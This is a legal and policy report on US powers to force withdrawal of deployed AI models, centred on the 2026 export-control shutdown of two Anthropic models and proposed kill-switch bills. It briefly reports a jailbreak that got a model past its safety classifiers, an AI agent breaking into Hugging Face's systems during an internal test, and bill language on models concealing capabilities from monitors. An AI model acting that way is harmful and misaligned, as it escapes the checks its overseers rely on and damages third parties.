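# Legal mechanisms that could force withdrawal of a deployed AI model in the United States

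## What it means to withdraw an AI model

Withdrawing an AI model means making it unavailable after people have begun using it. A withdrawal can apply to everyone or only to a defined group, and it can last a few weeks or be permanent. American courts and agencies have long had the power to force other products off the market. A judge can forbid a company to sell a product, and a safety agency can make the manufacturer recall it. Nearly all of these powers are older than the AI industry, and how well they suit an AI model depends a good deal on who holds copies of it.

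A federal order has taken leading models offline once. On June 12, 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to disable two of its Claude models for every customer, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

### Weights, and who holds them

The model is the trained system that produces answers, not the app or service that people see. The same model can power a chat app, a coding tool and a bank's help line, so an order against the chat app alone could leave the model running in the other two.

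Training an AI model produces a long list of numbers called weights. The developer runs large amounts of text and other data through the system, adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve, and saves the weights in a file. Running the model on a new request, called inference, means combining the request with the saved weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can do this without the developer's help. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

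A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls or rents, and users receive only its outputs. If a court orders the developer to stop offering the model, its engineers can close the interface that accepts requests, and within hours nobody outside the company can use it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and keep. Under the same order, its developer can take down the download page and stop its own servers, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working because they run on other people's machines and need no connection to the developer. The owners of those copies can also alter them and post them again under other names.

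Some cases fall in between. A developer may license its weights to a cloud company that runs them for its own customers, and then both companies have to act to withdraw the model. Thieves may also copy the weights of a hosted model, which leaves the developer in much the same position as Company B. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, lists the theft of weights among the incidents that a developer would have to report.

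Two bills in Congress treat open-weight models in opposite ways. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, covers a company only if it offers its system through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism." A company that only posted weights for download would probably not be covered, although the department would have to consider how companies make weights available whenever it revised the definitions. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, counts releasing an open-source system as deployment. It defines deployment in terms of access "outside the custody of the developer," and a developer would need custody of a model to take it back.

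### What an order can target

An order can target a model's weights, the running service, a single feature, a brand name, or a group of users. The consequences differ so much that "banning a model" means little unless the target is specified.

The most drastic form of withdrawal is destroying the model's weights. Lawyers call an order to do so "model deletion" or "algorithmic disgorgement", and the usual ground is that the developer built the model on unlawfully obtained data. The developer can then restore the product only by training again. An order to shut down the service stops inference but leaves the weights on disk, so the company can restart the model quickly if the order lapses. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that received a shutdown order would have to preserve the weights and its telemetry (records of how the system behaved).

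An order against a feature or a brand leaves the model in use. For example, a company ordered to stop a model from producing one kind of image could add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or outputs and blocks some of them. A company ordered to stop using a brand name could sell the same model under another name. The Kill Switch Act directs the department to consider a graduated series of similar measures: slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to an earlier version.

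An order that bars one group of users can cut off everyone if the company can't tell who belongs to the group. The June 2026 directive barred foreign nationals from two models, and Just Security reports that Anthropic complied by cutting off all users.

### Orders, requests and ordinary retirement

A company is compelled to withdraw a model when a legal order requires it and disobeying the order carries a penalty. The company knows what the order forbids and can usually challenge it before a judge.

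Companies also hold models back under pressure, without an order. The clearest recent example is a limited launch, not strictly a withdrawal. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to the public. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the company instead began with a preview for a small group of partners because the government asked it to. On July 8, 2026, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The request affected customers who wanted the model much as an order would have, but a company that agrees to a request has no ruling to appeal.

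The government could make such requests under a presidential order of June 2026, which sets up a voluntary framework for developers to give it access to certain advanced models 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners." Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order doesn't limit how long a model may remain restricted to those partners, so the government and a developer could in principle agree never to release it widely. The essay suggests that companies might go along because the leading firms gain official standing and some protection from competitors. That is a conjecture about motive, and the essay concedes that the framework may come to nothing. Still, such an agreement would keep a model from the public and leave very little for a court to review.

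Developers retire most models without outside involvement, when newer versions replace them. They do this partly to free computing capacity, and they move customers to the successor. Retirement matters here mainly because a lawsuit that takes three years may end in an order against a model that its developer shut down long before.

### Who can issue an order

Federal and state courts can issue injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. A company that disobeys one can be held in contempt and face fines and further restrictions. A court can act only after someone sues, such as a competitor, a copyright owner, a state attorney general or a federal agency.

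Federal agencies act under statutes that cover particular subjects. The Commerce Department controls exports, the Federal Trade Commission pursues unfair and deceptive business practices, and other agencies oversee cars, medical devices and household goods. Some agencies can issue binding orders themselves, while others must ask a court for one. Many cases end in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as its own order. The U.S. International Trade Commission, which hears complaints about unfair imports, can issue an exclusion order barring goods from entering the country.

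No U.S. statute in force in early December 2026 appears to give any of these bodies a general power to recall an AI model. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said in a statement reproduced in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, "No federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong." Trahan was arguing for new legislation, so she had a reason to stress the gap. But Just Security's essay on the June order reaches a similar view about approval before release, concluding that the president could not have made it mandatory without an existing or new statute. The order cites no statute.

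Members of Congress were unsure what power the government was using. Six days after the June shutdown, two Democrats and two Republicans asked the Commerce Department for its legal authorities and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). In August, the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration broader questions, including whether it meant to use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States.

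### Five questions for every route

Without a general recall power, anyone who wants a model withdrawn has to use a legal power created for another purpose. Five questions help compare these powers.

1. Who can start it? Any injured company can file some kinds of lawsuit, while only one cabinet officer can use certain national-security powers.
2. What must that party show? The answer may be a broken law, a safety defect, a likely future injury, or simply an official's judgment that a risk exists.
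3. How fast does it work? A letter can take effect the day it arrives. A trial can take years.
4. How far does it reach? This covers the target (weights, service, feature or users), the territory, and whether the order can do anything about copies that other people already hold.
5. What change would satisfy it? A company may be able to filter an output, buy a license, verify its users' identity or swap in a different model, and so keep selling. Lawyers call a change that takes a product outside the terms of an order a design-around.

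### Bills that would create a direct power

Several bills in Congress would give the government a power written specifically for AI models. The two House bills from July 2026 are detailed enough to answer all five questions, and their answers differ. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act. Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act.

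| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of Commerce; outside verifiers must refer imminent dangers within 72 hours |
| What must that party show? | That a "covered incident" has occurred | In a written finding, a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
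| How fast does it work? | An appeal does not pause the order | A provisional order can come first, without notice if the danger is too close |
| How far does it reach? | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to develop and earned their provider at least $500 million the year before | Models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including use inside the company |
| What ends the order? | No set expiry; the company can ask for reconsideration, then go to the D.C. Circuit | Meeting the stated conditions; otherwise it expires after 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final, renewable) |

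The Kill Switch Act would let the department act after an incident has happened, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act on a forecast. The Kill Switch Act defines incidents broadly. They include unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage, concealing a capability from a monitoring system even if no one is injured, and a "loss-of-control scenario," in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this last category could include many ordinary malfunctions, and the main protection against overuse is the requirement that the department's response be proportionate. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

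The bill also may not cover the breach that came to light just before its announcement. Lieu and Moran announced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software, and *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) described it against that background. Yet the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and it defines the companies it covers by the systems they offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could answer that the damage happened outside any test, on another company's servers, but the model's unreleased status would remain a difficulty. The draft is dated July 13, about a week before the disclosure,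 which explains part of the mismatch.

Trahan's office describes the emergency section of the July FRONTIER Act as the only way any federal actor could restrict an advanced model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. On that wording, the Commerce Department could no longer have used its export rules to address that kind of risk.

Newer proposals go further. A draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more bills or drafts that had appeared by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act from Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and the SAFE AI Act from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three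 would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would displace stronger state laws.

A power to block a model's release differs from a power to withdraw a model already in use. The MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on December 3, would mainly require developers to obtain a license before release. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to a recall. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues report that this authority would take effect almost at once, while most of the bill's other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

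Congress has enacted none of these. In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, though Lieu was pressing for passage before the session ended. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced in the next one. Lieu will then hold the fourth-ranking post in the new Democratic majority.

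## Export controls and the 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

Congress had not given anyone a general power to recall an AI model, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law, which was meant for goods and know-how leaving the country. The law lets the department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner. The department applied it to people sending requests to two Anthropic models over the internet, and Anthropic switched off both models for every customer the same night.

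### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safety classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic rates the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

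At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg News story, quotes the letter's central passage. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or transferring it to any foreign person. Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction but warned of criminal and civil penalties. Under the export control statute, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

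Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explained that evening that the order extended to foreigners inside the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Applying for a license for each user was hardly practical for a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. So Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

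Many of the people who lost access had no plausible connection to whatever danger prompted the shutdown. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating both models when Anthropic cut off its access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### The disputed bypass

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The two sides disagree about how serious the finding was.

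David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. As the law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarizes it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work, and officials turned to export controls as a last resort after they asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model and the company refused. An unnamed official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) also said that the administration had first sought a pause, but added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition by repairing Fable 5.

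Anthropic described a much smaller problem. On June 12 it said that it had seen the technique expose a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. In later tests by Anthropic, less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Sacks may have had this exploit code in mind, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned.

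Those tests are good evidence that the Amazon technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, even though the company with the most at stake ran them. They don't show whether the same weakness could have given attackers more. On that question, Anthropic cited thousands of hours of testing that had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing group, had tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong."

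The department has not published an assessment to compare with this. Jeffrey Kessler heads its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House hearing in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When a member of Congress pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI viewed the original safeguards as favorably as Anthropic reports, either it reached that view after the letter went out or the letter was based on another, undisclosed concern.

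### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. Over 80 security specialists and company executives, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now sufficient for "certain trusted partners," according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He dropped the license requirement for a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had weighed "diversion risks," the chance that a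 permitted user will pass a controlled item to a forbidden one. Officials could vet a short list of organizations, but they had no comparable way to vet Fable 5's public users.

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown.

By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new safety classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Harmless coding and debugging requests are also flagged more often than before. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that anyone who got past them would usually gain only something harmless. It says the Amazon finding was a case of this kind. If that is right,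 the new classifier mainly blocks routine defensive work and makes ordinary programmers' jobs harder.

The company also committed to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, and to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and share the fixes for testing. It also promised to assign staff and computing capacity to joint research and to help write a voluntary industry-wide security standard. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick mentions a promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but does not elaborate. Neither side has said whether these promises were a condition for lifting the controls, and Anthropic presents them partly as a continuation of earlier work.

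Anthropic also could not have ended the restriction by changing the product alone. The license requirement applied to the two models by name, whatever their safeguards, and would last until BIS revised or withdrew it. Anthropic therefore had to persuade an official, whereas a company ordered not to produce certain outputs can filter them and know that it has complied.

Part of the difficulty was that the industry and the government had no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do as much.

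### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military or intelligence uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Ordinarily, BIS publishes a rule that describes a type of item and states which destinations require a license, and exporters check whether their products fit the description.

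An "is informed" letter bypasses that process. BIS privately tells one company, without a public comment period, that it now needs a license for a particular item or customer, and the requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter. Kessler told the House committee that such letters also don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. The Commerce Department issued the June letter without interagency review, and its decision took effect within hours.

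According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule. Those letters concerned specific buyers. According to the same analysis, the June letter was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

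Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a license where it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an odd basis for an order against all foreigners, particularly since the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. Commerce's best answer is probably the risk of diversion, in which a user in France, for example, passes the model's help on to someone in China. But the same could happen with nearly any useful software, and if that possibility is enough to require a license, the regulation's list of countries barely limits BIS.

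The second provision is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 act. It allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and one example it lists is informing a single person that a license is required, so the form of the letter fits the statute. It is less clear whether the provision covers these models, because under the statute the government is supposed to identify such technologies through a process that involves several agencies and public notice.

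Four members of Congress raised this problem with Commerce on June 18 in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the statute's process and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and what criteria would lead the department to lift the requirement. In testimony a month later, Kessler explained why an "is informed" letter needs no interagency review, but not how the two models had become an identified emerging technology.

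### What a user of a hosted model receives

Both provisions regulate exports, so they help Commerce only if letting someone use the models counts as an export. Under section 734.13 of the regulations, the two main kinds of export are sending an item out of the country and the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law calls the second kind a deemed export and treats it as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer from Canada studies controlled blueprints in San Jose, the employer has in law exported them to Canada. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

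Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling: the weights, the content the models produce, and access to the running models. The legal case is strongest for the weights and weakest for access, which is what the letter cut off.

**Weights.** Giving a foreigner the weights looks like a release in the ordinary sense, and copying them to servers abroad would plainly be an export. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so an order limited to the weights would not have affected the public and would have barred only foreign employees who handle them directly. Rozenshtein notes that such an order might still have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards. The actual order did not cover citizens or permanent residents, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other. For that reason, Graylin and Rosenwasser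 (2026) go too far in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* when they conclude that the order locked out most of the labs' own engineers, even if the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading labs is as high as the 70% they cite.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of some advanced models on the Commerce Department's public control list. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so it had no such entry to enforce in June 2026.

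The regulations also exempt published software, at section 734.7. Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defense for Anthropic, but it seems weak for a hosted model. Anthropic had published no weights, and a company that argues its users receive only answers can't easily argue that it has already distributed the software to the public. The exemption suits open-weight models better. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so a letter to the developer would come too late even without the exemption.

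The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer from Fable 5 explaining how to build such a tool could therefore itself be controlled technology. This theory avoids the dispute over release because the user clearly receives the answer.

Harvard Law Review makes two objections to this theory. Lutnick restricted the models by name and did not mention outputs or say which controlled items the outputs might help someone build. And when BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, it said that potential access to technology is not a release. Answers that the model hasn't yet produced give at most potential access. Rozenshtein accepts that the theory supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so the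 legal question depends on the factual dispute about the bypass. On this theory, a good enough classifier would also remove the basis for the order, since harmless answers are not controlled technology.

Commerce's remaining argument is that using the model is itself an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as extending export law to the "mere usage" of a model. The department's past positions weigh against this argument. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a request and reads a reply, without seeing the weights or source code.

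The treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, so a company may give a foreign colleague in the United States a working copy of a program without exporting anything. It would be strange to treat the colleague's remote use of the program more strictly. However, the exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States, and sending object code abroad can still be an export. For a user in Toronto, Anthropic would have to argue that only an answer crossed the border.

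Commerce could reply that enough of a model's answers amount to the model itself. In distillation, a developer sends a trained model a very large number of questions and trains a second model on the replies, which transfers some of the first model's abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, though slowly and with difficulty, yet the regulations still exclude object code. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much more practical. But distillation requires bulk queries, so the risk would justify limits on very heavy or suspicious users and does little to explain an order against a single Canadian programmer.

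In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that the current rules don't reach such use. A vote in one chamber can't settle what an older statute means, and a legislator might support the bill just to remove doubt, but the bill would be unnecessary if Commerce's reading were already secure.

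Other laws would not clearly have served the government better. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, but they rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which forbids controls on "informational materials," and a model's answers might qualify. Free speech law is another obstacle, but its size is uncertain. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech at all.

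Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain." The assessments differ mostly because the provisions Lutnick cited fit the order less well than the general structure of export law had suggested.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

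Anthropic complied and negotiated, while one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the United States in federal district court in Washington on June 23. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for attorneys. Its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada, so part of its workforce would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreigners.

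Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had made the model integral to its platform. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also raised the argument about informational materials. Legion asked the judge to set the directive aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime. To get one, a plaintiff must show irreparable harm, and Legion claimed that it could never recover the ground its rivals were gaining during the suspension.

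Someone who objects to a federal agency's decision usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court strike down decisions that are arbitrary or poorly explained. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the Commerce Department's export decisions from that kind of review. To win in court, Legion would probably have had to show that the department had exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. That is harder than showing that Lutnick gave no reasons, which was the letter's most obvious defect.

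No judge ruled on whether the shutdown was legal. Legion dropped its case after the models came back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane, said the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process." Courts sometimes let a case continue when the government could easily repeat what it did, but Legion would have been paying to litigate over a model it could use again. Later challenges may also end without a decision, because a shutdown that lasts less than three weeks will be over before a court considers its legality, unless a judge rules on an emergency motion.

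### The June 2 order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the source of the voluntary framework for advanced models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order's third section has national security agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' abilities in cyber operations, then design a procedure through which a developer may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. The order also creates a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can cooperate on software vulnerabilities.

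*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that under the same section, none of this authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. The June 12 letter technically didn't contradict that sentence, since it relied on the export statute and not on the order, but in practice it still required a license for a model already on sale.

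According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers or who has seen it. A developer therefore can't tell from any public document whether following the framework would protect it from a letter like the one Anthropic received.

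OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day that Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5. OpenAI had already shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and it told officials which partners would take part. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the restricted launch "bad news." Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration extended its restrictions on Anthropic to GPT-5.6. The effect was similar, but OpenAI was acting on a request, not a license requirement.

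The Center for American Progress argues that the Anthropic letter worked as an implicit threat and that OpenAI took note of it. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but Kessler came close to making the threat explicit at the July hearing. Rep. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that the industry now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer stayed outside the June order's process.

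No second letter of this kind to an AI developer appears to have become public by early December 2026. The letters are confidential, however, so others may have been sent. Customers would notice if a popular model vanished, but they might never hear of a letter about an unreleased model.

### Arguments over the shutdown

Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on the company or extreme national-security hawkishness (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. The GPT-5.6 request two weeks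 later weakens the suspicion somewhat, because it shows that officials were also worried about a company on better terms with them. But some suspicion remains, because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a binding letter after launching.

The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus held Anthropic responsible. The company had called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release and had advertised the safeguards on Fable 5, so a government that took such warnings seriously might well act when someone got past the safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June that the government should be able to block models that outside testing shows to be unacceptably dangerous. The company objected that the June order involved no such testing and no defined procedure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly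 calls the result an arbitrary system that acts only after customers have come to depend on a model.

William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, is less sure that a better procedure would solve the problem. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that loose controls let adversaries obtain dangerous technology, while strict ones cut off revenue American companies need and encourage buyers to find substitutes. He lists night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption among the fields where this has happened. He also doubts any technical fix to a model's safeguards will last.

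Graylin and Rosenwasser think the search for substitutes began immediately. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promoted it as available regardless of borders. Japan's Sakana marketed a model as free of export-control risk. Models take too long to train for the shutdown to have caused these products to exist, but it gave their makers a selling point. Businesses that stay with American models have a more immediate problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company may itself be making deemed exports if its foreign employees can use a controlled model, even through an internal tool that passes along their requests.

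## Bans on foreign-owned software and exclusion from government purchasing

The June 2026 export letter restricted who could receive an American product, but other federal powers depend on who made the product. The government can bar software from the American market if a company in a hostile country controls it, and it has done so to a Russian antivirus program and, for less than a day, to TikTok. It can also stop buying from a foreign or American supplier it considers a security risk, as it has done with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and with Anthropic.

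### The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules

In May 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American communications technology. The Commerce Department carries out the order through rules at 15 C.F.R. Part 791, which let the Commerce Secretary prohibit or set conditions on transactions in information and communications technology, including software, cloud services and phone apps.

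The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2021) requires the department to establish both that the technology comes from a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over and that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The rules name Russia and China among the adversaries. The department may act on what a foreign government could force the supplier to do, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. An American company such as Anthropic would ordinarily not meet the first condition. Harvard Law Review considered Executive Order 13873 an even weaker basis than export law for the June shutdown, partly because the order's drafters had imports in mind.

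The rules also apply to American companies that handle the product. Federal regulations published in the eCFR define "dealing in" technology to include reselling, receiving and licensing it, so an order can bind an app store or a software company that builds the foreign code into its own product.

### The Kaspersky ban

Commerce first used these rules to ban a company's products in 2024, when it acted against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) shows how slowly the process can run. The Justice Department referred the matter to Commerce in August 2021. Commerce subpoenaed Kaspersky in May 2022, met with the company twice, and sent it a proposed ban in October 2023. Kaspersky objected and offered changes in January 2024. Commerce announced the final ban on June 20, nearly three years after the referral.

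The ban rested on three findings. Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the country's security service, which the company did not dispute. Kaspersky's program could expose Americans' data, because antivirus software works in the core of the operating system and can inspect almost anything on the machine. The same access would let someone install malicious code or withhold the updates the program needs to recognize new viruses. The department did not find that any of this had happened, and it treated how well the software caught viruses as irrelevant.

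Kaspersky proposed changes to its American staffing and operations, along with technical safeguards. The Commerce Department rejected them all, mainly because engineers in Russia would still write the code and have access to the systems. Kaspersky had almost no way to design around this objection, because it couldn't easily end its ties to Russia.

The ban took effect in two stages. From July 20, 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with American customers. From September 29 it could no longer send updates to existing customers or run its cloud network in the United States, and nobody could resell its antivirus software or build it into other products. The department exempted training, consulting and threat reports that were purely informational.

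The ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software did not require anyone to delete installed copies. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Bans Kaspersky Over Alleged Kremlin Links* (2024) reports that Commerce told customers they could keep using the program without penalty, at their own risk, and that the delay before updates ended gave them time to switch. But antivirus software loses its usefulness within weeks if it no longer learns about new viruses, so ending the updates had most of the effect of a recall. Shortly before the deadline, Kaspersky replaced its program on many American computers with UltraAV, another company's product, and some customers complained that they had never agreed to the change.

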